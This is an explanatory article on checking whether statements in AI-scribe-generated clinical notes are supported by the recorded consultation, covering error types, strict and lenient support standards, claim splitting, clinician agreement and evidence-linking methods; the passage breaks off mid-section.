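# Checking whether each statement in a generated medical summary is supported by the source conversation

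## How a consultation becomes a note, and what a support check does

An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. It works from the ordinary conversation between clinician and patient, whereas older dictation software needs the clinician to speak the note itself. A large language model (a program trained to predict text, and so able to write and summarise it) turns the conversation into a structured document. The clinician then reads, corrects and signs the draft.

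Some drafts include findings that nobody stated or omit things that somebody said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified error in 31% of the notes, though that share depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. One response is support checking, in which a person or a program takes each statement in the draft, finds the part of the conversation it is based on, and decides whether that part justifies it.

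### From speech to a signed note

Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* that each stage in producing a note works only from the output of the stage before it. A microphone picks up the voices and background noise, and the device stores the signal as a series of numbers. Speech recognition software converts the numbers into words, choosing the most likely wording when several would fit the sound. Other software then groups the speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. The result is a transcript divided into turns, each an uninterrupted stretch of speech by one speaker. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one such service, called HealthScribe. Its transcript file gives a time for every word and a speaker role for every turn, and sorts the turns into history, findings, assessment and plan, and small talk.

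A language model then drafts the note from the transcript and instructions about format. Some products also give it material from the patient's health record, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Even notes written by people reword much of the conversation. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) used 6,862 real visits with notes written by trained annotators. On average, 24% of the words in a note and 85% of its three-word sequences did not occur in the conversation. Searching the transcript for the note's wording is therefore a poor way to check the note.

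Those notes followed the SOAP layout, which has four parts:

- **Subjective:** what the patient reports.
- **Objective:** what the clinician observed, for example in an examination or a laboratory result.
- **Assessment:** the clinician's judgement, typically a diagnosis.
- **Plan:** the tests, medicines and other treatment to come.

The four parts depend on speech to very different degrees. Patients tell their history aloud, but doctors pressing on an abdomen may not say what they feel. Kuhn lists unspoken observations, gestures and unvoiced reasoning among the things that may never reach the software, even though the note has headings for them.

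An unsupported statement can enter at any point along this path. A cough can cover an answer, and a later stage may then fill the gap. Speech recognition can put a wrong word into the transcript. At the Dutch cardiology clinic in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the heart drug nebivolol came out as "patient reports no fun". A wrong speaker label can turn the doctor's question into something the patient reported. Even when the transcript is flawless, the language model can reverse a denial, state a possibility as fact or add details that nobody mentioned because they fit a familiar clinical pattern. NHS England warns of software that mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. The cardiology clinic once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had described their history of cancer. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues,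 2026) adds that, after drafting, someone can paste a good note into the wrong patient's record.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes the user of the scribe accountable for the note and requires a check every time. It also allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript after sign-off, unless it still needs them to monitor the tool. If they are deleted, anyone who later doubts a statement can't compare it with the conversation, so that check should happen before the note is signed.

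### An invented telephone consultation

In an invented phone call, a patient tells a doctor about having had burning in the stomach after meals for three weeks. The doctor asks about vomiting, and the patient answers "No". The patient takes ibuprofen, a painkiller that can irritate the stomach lining, most days. The doctor asks about drug allergies, but the answer is inaudible. The doctor proposes omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, but immediately withdraws the proposal. The doctor then tells the patient to stop ibuprofen and says that the practice will book a blood test. Neither names a diagnosis.

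The scribe's draft contains seven statements. A statement here means the smallest part of a note that can be true or false by itself, though deciding how small to go often takes judgement.

| No. | Part of the note | Statement | Result of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subjective | Three weeks of epigastric burning after meals | Supported |
| 2 | Subjective | Denies vomiting | Supported |
| 3 | Assessment | Likely ibuprofen-related gastritis | Depends on the standard |
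| 4 | Subjective | No known drug allergies | Unsupported: inaudible answer |
| 5 | Objective | Abdomen soft and non-tender | Unsupported: no examination |
| 6 | Plan | Omeprazole started | Contradicted: proposal withdrawn |
| 7 | Plan | Blood test performed | Contradicted: test still to come |

The draft leaves out the advice to stop ibuprofen.

A statement in the note is supported if the conversation justifies it under a stated standard, which may be strict or lenient. Otherwise, it is unsupported. Some unsupported statements also contradict the conversation, meaning that the speakers said something incompatible with them. An omission is something important in the conversation that is missing from the note.

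Many papers use the word hallucination for some or all of this, but they define it differently. O'Kane and colleagues treat hallucinations and omissions as separate categories. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a proposal for evaluating SOAP notes, counts contradictions as hallucinations. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025), which covers summaries of hospital discharge documents rather than of conversations, also counts the omission of key details as hallucination. Two papers can therefore report hallucination rates for the same notes but count different kinds of errors.

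Statement 1 puts the patient's words into clinical language. "Epigastric" refers to the upper middle part of the abdomen, which is a fair reading of burning in the stomach after meals. Statement 2 is supported by two turns, because the reader needs the question to know what "No" denies.

Statement 3 is the hardest to judge. The symptoms, the regular ibuprofen and the advice to stop taking the drug all suggest gastritis, which is inflammation of the stomach lining. The doctor may well have had it in mind but did not say it. A checker that follows *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) would reject the statement, because that paper's instructions exclude facts that are merely plausible and clinical inferences that go beyond what the dialogue directly supports. *Beyond Literal Summarization* accepts inferences that a trained clinician would reasonably draw from the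 symptoms, so the statement could pass under its rule.

Statement 4 turns a gap in the recording into a reassuring fact. The patient may have said "none" or "penicillin". Fox and colleagues found a real case of the opposite error. In a consultation about chest pain, the answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a later clinician to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A sound draft would have left the question open. The instructions in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* are to always accept entries such as "Not documented", because such entries record a gap and assert nothing about the patient.

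Statement 5 has no possible source in the call because a clinician cannot feel an abdomen over the telephone. Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues audited recorded examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one such call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still included an examination section describing the rash.

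Statement 6 would pass a keyword search because the doctor did say "omeprazole", but the draft omits the withdrawal. The closest real counterpart in the audit concerns a thumb spica, a type of splint. The clinician proposed one, immediately corrected this ("sorry yeah not a thumb spica") and chose a wrist brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into the categories they had taken from earlier studies. All their examples come from a single consultation, so they show that the error occurs but provide very little evidence of how often.

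The test in statement 7 is real, and only the tense is wrong. Fox and colleagues report the same error with an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The patient still had to arrange it with reception, but the note recorded it as done in clinic that day. This small change in wording matters in practice because a colleague who reads that a test has taken place has no reason to book it.

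The missing advice makes the draft worse than its seven statements appear individually. The note as a whole describes a patient who has started omeprazole and may carry on with ibuprofen, although the doctor did not recommend either.

### Support and truth

A statement is supported if the conversation backs it, and true if it describes the patient correctly. It can be supported but false, or true but unsupported.

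The patient's abdomen may be soft and non-tender. Statement 5 would then be true, but the call would still not support it. In a clinic, this can happen innocently, because a doctor may examine someone in silence and write down the findings afterwards. In one workflow tested in *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, the physician recorded the whole encounter and then dictated any examination details onto the recording after the appointment, so that the recording supported those findings too. Similarly, a checker that sees only the transcript will flag an allergy that a scribe copied correctly from the health record.

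Conversely, if the patient misremembered and the burning began six weeks ago, Statement 1 is false but still fully supported, because it accurately reports what the patient said. Clinicians also say things that are wrong. NHS England gives the example of a professional who says during a recorded conversation that someone has a diagnosis they do not have. The recording still accurately captures the conversation.

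Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, built this separation into a test for generated text of all kinds, not just medical text. Let *s* be a statement and *P* the parts of a source offered as evidence for it. The statement is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer would affirm "According to this call, the patient has had three weeks of burning" but not "According to this call, the abdomen is soft". The test does not check whether *P* itself is correct, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

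Some support checks forbid the use of outside knowledge. *AgenticSum* (2026), a system for summarising clinical text, instructs its checking model to treat the source document as the only ground truth, to use no clinical knowledge or common sense, and to ignore plausibility. This strictness is reasonable because invented findings are usually plausible, which makes plausibility weak evidence that anyone mentioned them. But no checker can follow the rule completely. Recognising that "epigastric burning" restates the patient's complaint takes some clinical knowledge. Even Rashkin and colleagues' simplest example, that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, requires working out his age from his date of birth and the album's release date. Every support check allows some inference, and the disagreement is over how much.

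### The four steps of a check

A check begins by splitting the note into statements. If the draft contained the sentence "Likely ibuprofen-related gastritis, omeprazole started", a single verdict would have to cover both a debatable inference and a plain contradiction. Statement 1 could be split further, because it gives a place, a duration and a relation to meals, and a scribe could get any one of them wrong. Each piece must also make sense alone. Rashkin and colleagues point out that nobody can assess "He was 25 years old" without knowing who he was and when. Similarly, a checker reading "denies vomiting" needs to know that it refers to this patient and the present illness.

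The next step is to link each statement to the turns that are supposed to be its source. For Krishna and colleagues' collection, annotators did this by hand, marking an average of 3.84 supporting utterances for each sentence of each note, though most often only one. HealthScribe automatically attaches transcript references to every sentence in its summaries. A link only identifies a possible source. Statement 6 could be linked to the turn in which the doctor suggests omeprazole and still be wrong. Statement 5 has no source at all, so a program that must link every sentence will have to link it to something irrelevant.

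A reviewer then judges whether the conversation supports each statement. The reviewer may be a clinician or a large language model, known in this role as an LLM judge. Much of the technical work treats support as entailment, meaning that if a passage is true, the statement must be true too. Some checkers return only a 1 or 0 for each statement, while *AgenticSum* asks for a label, an explanation and a list of the offending phrases. The reviewer needs to see enough of the conversation to catch a change of mind. A reviewer who reads the proposal of omeprazole but not its later withdrawal may wrongly accept statement 6.

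Last, the software shows the result to the clinician while the draft is still open for editing, ideally with the relevant turns beside the statement. The doctor in the invented call can delete statement 5 and correct statements 6 and 7 from memory, but should ring the patient back about statement 4. The doctor may decide that gastritis was indeed the working diagnosis and keep statement 3, which then rests on the doctor's own authority and no longer needs support from the conversation.

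All four steps start from the note, so none of them can detect what it leaves out. To find the missing advice about ibuprofen, a reviewer has to start from the conversation, list what mattered in it, and look for each item in the note.

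## Which statements count as supported

Before judging a note, a checker has to decide how much text to judge at once and how far a statement may go beyond the speakers' words. Both choices affect how many errors the checker counts for the same note and conversation.

### Splitting the note

Suppose the scribe in the invented telephone call had written the history as one sentence: "Stomach burning for three weeks, comes on after meals, takes ibuprofen most days, denies vomiting, no known drug allergies." The call supports the first four of these five facts, but the answer about allergies was inaudible. A reviewer who judges whole sentences would report an error rate of 100%, while one who judges each fact separately would report 20%. The sentence-level rate is closer to the share of sentences the doctor has to edit, and the fact-level rate is closer to the share of the content that is wrong.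 Judging facts separately also locates the error, so the doctor can remove only the allergy entry.

Before a sentence is split at its commas, its pronouns have to be replaced with what they refer to, while the surrounding text still makes that clear. If the note went on "Takes it with food, and it is worse at night", the first "it" would be the ibuprofen and the second the burning. Dates need similar care, because a patient may say "yesterday" where the note gives a calendar date. Fox and colleagues point out that a scribe in ordinary use legitimately knows the date of the visit and may work from it. A checker with an undated transcript can't work out the date, so it will flag a correct one as unsupported.

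Splitting a sentence into pieces can also reverse the meaning of a negative. Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022), in *Consultation Checklists*, split notes automatically at punctuation and conjunctions. Such a rule would split "No guarding or rigidity", two signs that a doctor feels for in the abdomen, into "No guarding" and "rigidity", and the second piece asserts what the note denies. Savkov and colleagues dealt with this by telling their reviewers to read the full sentence before marking any item, because an item may mean nothing in isolation. That works for people who have the whole note, but not for a program that sends each piece to a model separately.

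Many methods therefore have a language model rewrite the text as short statements instead of cutting it into pieces. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023), a well-known early method for general text, breaks a generated text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It then reports the share of these facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to medical text, using GPT-4 to break notes into "subclaims" of one fact each.

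Claim precision, the main accuracy score in *DocLens*, is the share of a generated note's subclaims that follow from a note a person wrote about the same consultation. It therefore doesn't measure whether the conversation supports those subclaims. If a patient mentions a father's ulcers and the generated note records them, the subclaim is counted as an error when the human author left them out. A guess that the examination was normal is counted as correct if the human author also wrote that, even if nobody said so during the consultation. Only the separate citation scores compare the generated note with the conversation.

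### How differently models split the same text

*FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the splitting step by itself. Four models from 2024 each split 2,168 records from three US hospital systems into facts. The records were not notes of recorded conversations. From the same discharge summaries, o1-mini produced 1.55 facts per sentence and Llama 3 8B produced 0.60. Clinicians then reviewed the splits of 20 records and judged whether each fact was correct, made sense on its own and contained only one piece of information.

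| Model | Facts per sentence, discharge summaries | Correct | Makes sense alone | Only one fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.98 | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 | 45% | 95% | 74% |

An average below one fact per sentence means that the model produced no facts for some sentences. Llama 3 produced facts for only about a fifth of the sentences in discharge summaries and daily progress notes. But more facts do not necessarily mean better coverage. GPT-4o and o1-mini scored almost the same on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness for discharge summaries (86.8 and 86.7), though o1-mini wrote about a fifth more facts.

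The splits were weakest on completeness. Only one of the 20 reviewed captured everything in its record, and some long records yielded more than 200 facts and still lost content. This is a serious fault in a support check because the judge never evaluates a statement that the splitter drops. If the splitter drops an invented allergy, for example, the check won't flag it. Current models probably split better than these did, but a developer can only find out by comparing the list of statements with the note.

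The splitter also sets the denominator of the error rate. If a 100-sentence document contains three wrong facts, a splitter that extracts 0.60 facts per sentence gives an error rate of 3 in 60, or 5%. One that extracts 1.55 facts per sentence gives 3 in 155, or about 2%, assuming that all three errors are still present after splitting. Error rates per statement are therefore comparable only if the same method produced the statements.

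Human reviewers also need rules for counting errors. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers a sheet of worked examples. Correcting "16 times a day" to "6 times a day" counted as one error. Correcting "vomiting for 3 days" to "vomiting for 6 days, intermittent" counted as two, an incorrect statement for the duration and an omission for the missing "intermittent".

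### A rule that allows no inference

*AgenticSum* has one of the strictest definitions of support. Its checking model may not use clinical knowledge and may accept a statement only if the source states it "explicitly and unambiguously". Anything that requires inference is "Not Entailed". The system checks one sentence at a time, so a single unsupported phrase fails the whole sentence. Its developers ran it on hospital records and on 1,473 conversations between patients and doctors.

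One worked example, from a hospital record, shows the kind of error the rule catches. The patient had been well "until 10 days ago", a scan had found a mass in the head, and the laboratory had not yet reported what it was. The generated summary described a 10-year-old male with metastatic disease and gave the pending laboratory result as a benign tumour. The checker flagged the age, the metastatic disease and the benign tumour. It also objected that the record did not give the patient's sex, although the record refers to the patient as "he". Someone still has to decide what counts as explicit, because a checker told not to infer may not accept a pronoun as evidence of the patient's sex.

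A strict rule is easier to apply because the reviewer doesn't have to judge what a competent doctor would conclude. But a checker that flags every medical term will also flag those that correctly restate what was said in plain language, and these false alarms will make real errors, such as an invented examination, hard to find.

### Five tiers of support

*Beyond Literal Summarization* rejects that approach. It comes from Augnito Research, whose staff work for a company that sells clinical documentation software. The company benefits from a standard that counts fewer errors in generated notes, which doesn't refute the argument but is a reason to examine the evidence closely. The paper proposes sorting statements into five tiers, with the second divided into two parts.

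| Tier | Relation to the conversation | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | "I have a headache" becomes "headache" | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | Pain after every meal becomes "postprandial pain" | Supported |
| 2b | Drug-name equivalent | Glucophage becomes "metformin" | Supported |
| 3 | Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely peptic ulcer disease" | Supported |
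| 4 | Overreach | "Family history of colorectal cancer", with no basis in the conversation | Unsupported |
| 5 | Contradiction | An allergy to penicillin becomes an allergy to sulfonamides | Unsupported |

Few clinicians would dispute the first two tiers or the last. The disagreement is over the third tier, inference, and where it ends and the fourth, overreach, begins. An inference is supposed to have some basis in the conversation and an overreach none, but "some basis" is a matter of degree. For example, burning after meals is a basis for suspecting an ulcer, but also for suspecting several other conditions.

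The Augnito team tested two LLM judges on SOAP notes that a language model had written from 100 anonymised transcripts across a range of specialties. The team instructed the first judge to mark anything the conversation did not directly state as a hallucination, and it flagged 35.2% of statements on average. They instructed the second to accept paraphrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. For each statement, the second judge also received entries retrieved from SNOMED CT (a standard clinical vocabulary), ICD-10 (the international classification of diagnoses) and lists of equivalent drug names. It flagged 9.1% of statements, and human annotators flagged 10.4%. *Beyond Literal Summarization* concludes that the first judge's extra flags came from the design of the evaluation and not from errors in the notes.

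### What the matching averages leave open

The closeness of 9.1% and 10.4% is limited evidence for the second judge because it shows only that the judge and the humans flagged similar numbers of statements. If the humans flag ten of 100 statements and the judge flags nine, the two could differ on as few as one statement, when the judge's nine are all among the humans' ten, or as many as 19, when the judge misses every error the humans found. *Beyond Literal Summarization* does not report how often the judge and the humans agreed on individual statements, so its results fit either case or anything in between. This also weakens its interpretation of the 24.8-point difference between the strict judge and the humans as valid statements that the strict judge wrongly flagged, because that interpretation assumes the strict judge also flagged everything the humans did.

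The cause of the fall from 35.2% to 9.1% is also unclear, because the second judge differed from the first in several ways. It had a new definition of support, retrieved vocabulary, a fixed sequence of reasoning steps and an instruction to look for evidence across all four parts of the note. The new definition alone could explain the fall. When Fox and colleagues changed only the review instruction, the share of candidate errors that their model reviewer upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

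The strict judge in this comparison was also very literal. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and it rejected lisinopril because the transcript used the brand name Zestril. A checker that recognised medical synonyms and brand names would avoid these false alarms without accepting any inferred diagnoses. The published results do not divide the fall by tier, so they don't show how much of it came from recognising synonyms, which is uncontroversial, and how much from the more disputed step of accepting diagnoses.

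The Augnito team printed one consultation in full, which gives some idea of what the lenient judge accepts. A man describes three weeks of burning pain in the upper stomach and says he takes ibuprofen almost daily. The doctor presses on his abdomen, orders tests, stops the ibuprofen and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach. The judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but nobody in the transcript mentions a pulse, temperature or blood pressure reading. It also accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist if the symptoms persist, on the grounds that guidelines recommend this, although the doctor never mentioned a referral.

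The printed note contains other details that are missing from the transcript. It gives the patient's age as 54, which may come from a chart, or anonymisation may have removed it from the transcript. It also gives him a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year is a pack a day for a year, but the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years, not how much. The published breakdown of verdicts includes neither detail. The two statements it lists as genuine fabrications, the family history of colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy, are not in the printed note. The example therefore shows that the second judge accepts good translations, but not that it catches the unsupported details in the note.

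### Should an inferred diagnosis pass?

One argument for accepting inference is that the assessment section of a note exists to record a clinical judgement. If it only listed symptoms in the patient's words, the next doctor would have to do the reasoning again. Doctors often do not name a working diagnosis in front of the patient, though their questions and orders make it fairly clear. *Beyond Literal Summarization* also warns that if evaluators penalize every inference, developers will train scribes to write notes that match the transcript but are clinically incomplete, perhaps dangerously so.

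This argument is persuasive for translation and summary but much weaker for diagnoses, because it ignores who drew the inference. A doctor who writes "peptic ulcer disease" by hand has reached that conclusion, but when a scribe writes it, the software has inferred it, and the doctor may have had something else in mind or may not have decided. In the printed consultation, the patient asks whether it is serious, and the doctor replies that they will need to do some tests. The draft's assessment reads "Peptic ulcer disease", without a "likely". Once the doctor signs the note, any later reader will take that line as the doctor's diagnosis.

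Under the lenient test, a statement is supported if a trained clinician could reasonably draw that conclusion from the conversation. But the medical record depends on whether the clinician in the conversation drew it, and a transcript in which nobody names a diagnosis can't settle that. The specialist referral is even harder to defend under this test, because a guideline is evidence of what doctors should decide rather than a record of what someone decided to do, as a plan is.

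The tiers are useful even to someone who rejects the verdicts attached to them, because a checker could report the tier instead of a plain yes or no. Paraphrases and drug names would then pass without a flag, while the checker would mark an inferred diagnosis as the software's inference for the doctor to adopt or delete. The doctor would need to spend a moment on each inferred item. An evaluator could also calculate both the strict and the lenient error rate from the same set of judgements.

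### How far clinicians agree on what is an error

An evaluator could adopt clinicians' standard if clinicians agreed with one another. Moramarco and colleagues had five general practitioners listen to 57 mock consultations and correct five notes for each consultation, marking every incorrect statement they found. Software had written four of the notes and the doctor who held the consultation had written the fifth, but the researchers did not tell the practitioners this.

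The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements per note, below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, gives as the lowest acceptable value. Since two reviewers can reach the same count by marking different passages, Moramarco and colleagues also compared the words each had marked and found an overlap score of 0.431 out of 1. The Augnito results don't include this kind of comparison.

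Reviewers counted an average of 1.3 incorrect statements in the doctors' own notes and 3.9 in the generated ones. The study's lead clinician checked two of the doctors' notes against the recordings. In one, the doctor had described the patient's vomiting as "mainly bilious", meaning that it contained bile. The patient had not used the word, and the lead clinician agreed with the reviewers that it was an error. In the doctor's defence, he said that doctors conventionally write "bilious" for vomit without warning signs, and that this one had probably done so from habit. A reviewer with the same habit would not mark the word as an error.

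The other note said that a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure could not remember the last check-up for either condition and did not test blood sugar at home. Two of the five reviewers marked parts of this as incorrect. The lead clinician found no errors in the note and thought the consulting doctor had inferred the disputed lines, following clinical convention. Yet when describing the recording, the lead clinician summarized the patient as saying that the last diabetes blood test was three weeks earlier. A strict reader would say this contradicts the note's statement about the diabetes check-up. Moramarco and colleagues doubt that the task has a single correct answer.

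Savkov and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, tried to reduce the disagreement by having one clinician listen to the consultation and list every fact in it, relevant or not. Other clinicians then judge each item of the note against this checklist instead of the recording. Three clinicians did this for notes on 20 real consultations, after practising together and discussing their disagreements. Their alpha was 0.672 for whether an item was correct and 0.726 for error counts. The second figure was higher than the earlier study's 0.541, but Savkov and colleagues caution that the two studies used different data and different numbers of reviewers.

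Part of that improvement comes from the reviewers all relying on a checklist based on one person's hearing of the consultation, and that checklist can be wrong. When the reviewers listened to the audio afterwards, they changed 3.91% of their answers, mostly from incorrect to correct, because the checklist had left out something the patient said. A checklist for a ten-minute consultation averaged 56 items and took about an hour to write, so the method suits a research project better than a working clinic.

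Munnangi and colleagues found a similar level of agreement on hospital records. Their clinical experts used written instructions to judge whether one passage followed from another, and their agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. With clear rules and fixed text, clinicians seem to reach roughly this level of agreement and not much more.

The lowest figure comes from a blinded 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, which asked ten clinicians whether documentation errors that had already been flagged were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Researchers conventionally call that "fair". The figure is not directly comparable with the others, and flagged errors are probably harder to agree on than a whole note, most of which nobody would dispute. But a support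 checker would show clinicians flagged statements, so this is the more relevant of the two tests.

There is no shared standard for deciding whether a statement is supported. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a 2026 review of how researchers evaluate digital scribe software, found that none of the studies it covered used an established, published validation framework. Clinicians' verdicts remain the best available reference for an automatic checker, but a checker's verdict that differs from one clinician's may well match another's.

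### The seven statements under both rules

The draft from the invented telephone call shows where the choice of standard matters. The strict column follows the rule in *AgenticSum*, and the lenient column follows the tiers in *Beyond Literal Summarization*.

| No. | Statement | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three weeks of epigastric burning after meals | Doubtful: "epigastric" is a translation | Supported: paraphrase |
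| 2 | Denies vomiting | Supported | Supported: direct statement |
| 3 | Likely ibuprofen-related gastritis | Unsupported | Supported: inference |
| 4 | No known drug allergies | Unsupported | Unsupported: overreach |
| 5 | Abdomen soft and non-tender | Unsupported | Unsupported: overreach |
| 6 | Omeprazole started | Unsupported | Unsupported: contradiction |
| 7 | Blood test performed | Unsupported | Unsupported: contradiction |

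Under the strict rule, five or six of the seven statements fail (71% or 86%), depending on how the reviewer interprets "epigastric". Under the lenient rule, four fail (57%). Splitting statement 1 into place, duration and relation to meals lowers the lenient failure rate to four in nine (44%), even though the note's wording is unchanged. Also splitting statement 5 into "soft" and "non-tender" raises the rate to five in ten (50%).

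The four statements most likely to harm the patient should fail under either rule. But the lenient judge's instructions could let some of them pass, because they allow "standard clinical summary" phrases that fit the overall picture, and "no known drug allergies" and "abdomen soft and non-tender" are both standard phrases. A judge that accepts "in no acute distress" without any vital signs in the conversation might accept these too.

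Statement 6 shows a problem with the order of the steps. Under the instructions, the judge first searches for a direct mention of the claim and, if it finds one, marks the claim as supported and stops. Because the doctor did mention omeprazole, a judge that follows the steps literally will stop before it reaches the withdrawal, even though the same instructions say elsewhere that a claim contradicting a stated fact must fail. Looking for a later correction before accepting a match fixes this, and a strict judge needs that step just as much.

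## Linking a statement to the part of the conversation it came from

Most of a consultation is not the source of anything in the note. Schloss and Konam (2020), in *Towards an Automated SOAP Note*, describe 8,130 recorded visits for which annotators marked the evidence behind every item in the note. About 63% of the utterances were evidence for nothing. (An utterance here is roughly a sentence, so one turn may contain several.)

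The relevant parts of a conversation are hard to match with the note. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a collection of doctor-patient dialogues with notes, compares its own material with a sample of real consultations. In the real ones, 84% of note sentences had a matching passage in the transcript, but the average text similarity between the two was only 0.15. About two thirds of the matches crossed, meaning the note gave the facts in a different order from the conversation. A linking program therefore can't rely on shared wording or order. It must also be able to return no link, because 16% of the sentences had no matching passage.

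Developers make links in four main ways, which differ in what the link records.

| Method | When linking happens | What the link records |
|---|---|---|
| Select first, then write | Before writing | The passages that the writing model received |
| Similarity | After writing | The passage closest in meaning to the sentence |
| Model-written citation | Usually during writing | The passages that the model names as its source |
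| Attention weights | During writing | The passages with the most weight in the model's calculations |

### Selecting the evidence before writing

Cluster2Sent, the system that Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2020, chooses the evidence first and then writes a sentence about it. They built it on the 6,862 visits described earlier, in which annotators had marked supporting utterances for every sentence of every note. The average visit lasted about nine minutes and produced a note of 27 sentences, spread over up to 15 sections such as medications and family history. The system takes a transcript as input and works in three steps:

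1. A classifier reads each utterance along with its neighbours. For each section, it estimates the probability that the utterance is evidence for something there. One utterance can serve several sections.
2. Within each section, the program groups the selected utterances that lie close together. Two of them join if no more than a set number of utterances separates them, and groups keep merging until no two are that close.
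3. A language model receives one group and the name of the section, and writes one sentence.

Each sentence in the output note is already linked to the group of utterances it came from. Grouping utterances by distance suited these conversations, since 82% of the annotators' own groups with more than one utterance were unbroken stretches of the transcript.

Krishna and colleagues compared Cluster2Sent with a model that wrote the whole note directly from the transcript. They first used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a generated note shares with the annotator's note. The best version of Cluster2Sent scored 57.5 and the direct model scored 49.6. Part of this eight-point gain came from T5, a better pretrained language model that the direct approach couldn't use because it needed too much memory to process whole transcripts. When both systems generated text with the same older model, the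 gain was six points.

Shared words are weak evidence of accuracy, so trained annotators also rated every sentence in the notes for 45 conversations. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Rating | Direct model | Cluster2Sent, same writer | Cluster2Sent, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 61.4% | 66.9% | 72.9% |
| False | 10.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Incoherent | 16.9% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
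| Repetitive | 10.0% | 10.0% | 11.5% |

The annotators could not decide whether the remaining 1% or so of sentences were true. Krishna and colleagues summarise the ratings as "yield", the share of a note's sentences that an editor could keep. Yield rose from 62.0% for the direct model to 74.7% for Cluster2Sent with T5. Most of that rise came from fewer incoherent sentences, while the share of false sentences stayed at around one in ten. Current models rarely write incoherent sentences, so a developer who adopted this design today would do so mainly for the links.

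The model is given only the linked group of utterances when it writes a sentence, so any detail in the sentence that is missing from the group must come from the model itself. A reviewer can find such additions without reading the rest of the transcript.

Unsupported sentences are easy to produce, however. Krishna and colleagues gave their writer, T5, a passage in which a patient mentioned a fractured leg, and asked for sentences in several sections. Under medications, T5 wrote "xarelto", a blood thinner that the passage did not mention. Under immunizations, it wrote that the patient had had immunizations. It based these sentences on what such sections usually contain. Something similar could happen with statement 5 in the invented telephone call. If a classifier filed the patient's complaint of burning under "examination", the writer might well report a soft, non-tender abdomen. If the classifier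 filed nothing there, the writer would correctly write nothing for that section.

A sentence can also match its group and still mislead, because the group leaves out context. One patient in the study was asked about chest pain twice, first about the present and later about the moments before a past fall. The system handled the two passages separately, so the note recorded chest pain as both denied and confirmed, with no indication that the answers concerned different times. Statement 6 carries the same risk. The doctor proposed omeprazole and immediately withdrew the suggestion, so the program would group the two remarks, but only if the classifier selected both. It might not select a remark like "actually, let's leave that", which doesn't name a drug.

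The classifier was the weak part of Cluster2Sent, with an F1 score of 41 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of selected utterances that annotators had also marked, with recall, the share of marked utterances that the classifier selected. For allergies, recall was only 12%. Some of the disagreement with the annotators may be harmless, since speakers repeat themselves and a different utterance can support the same fact. But better selection would clearly have helped, because ROUGE-1 rose to about 66 when Krishna and colleagues gave T5 the annotators' selections and groups instead.

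In *TracSum* (2025), which tested summaries of medical texts rather than conversations, selecting the source sentences before writing made the summaries more accurate, while adding the full text made them more complete. That fits the chest pain example, where the writer needed more context than its group contained.

*FactsR* (2025), from the documentation company Corti, extracts facts during the consultation and writes the note from a list that the clinician can edit. Clinicians removed an average of 6.3 facts per note and added 4.1. The final note scored 0.914 for grounding in the transcript, compared with 0.971 for a note written in one step, partly because clinicians' additions may have no source in the conversation. Such additions should be labelled as the clinician's.

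A system can select relevant parts of a conversation without giving the reader a usable link to them. Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026), in *JYVA at BeTraC*, trained a model to write notes directly from audio, with 96 learned filters divided among the parts of the SOAP note. The filters reduced unsupported claims from 1.3% to 0.4%, according to an automatic check for words shared with the dialogue or a reference note. A check of that kind would probably pass "omeprazole started". But the filters produce lists of numbers, and the writing model also receives the whole recording, so the system has no selected turn to show a clinician.

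### Finding the most similar passage after writing

Similarity linking works on any finished draft. It needs no marked evidence and no access to the model that wrote the note. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that sentences with related meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The program then compares two vectors *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

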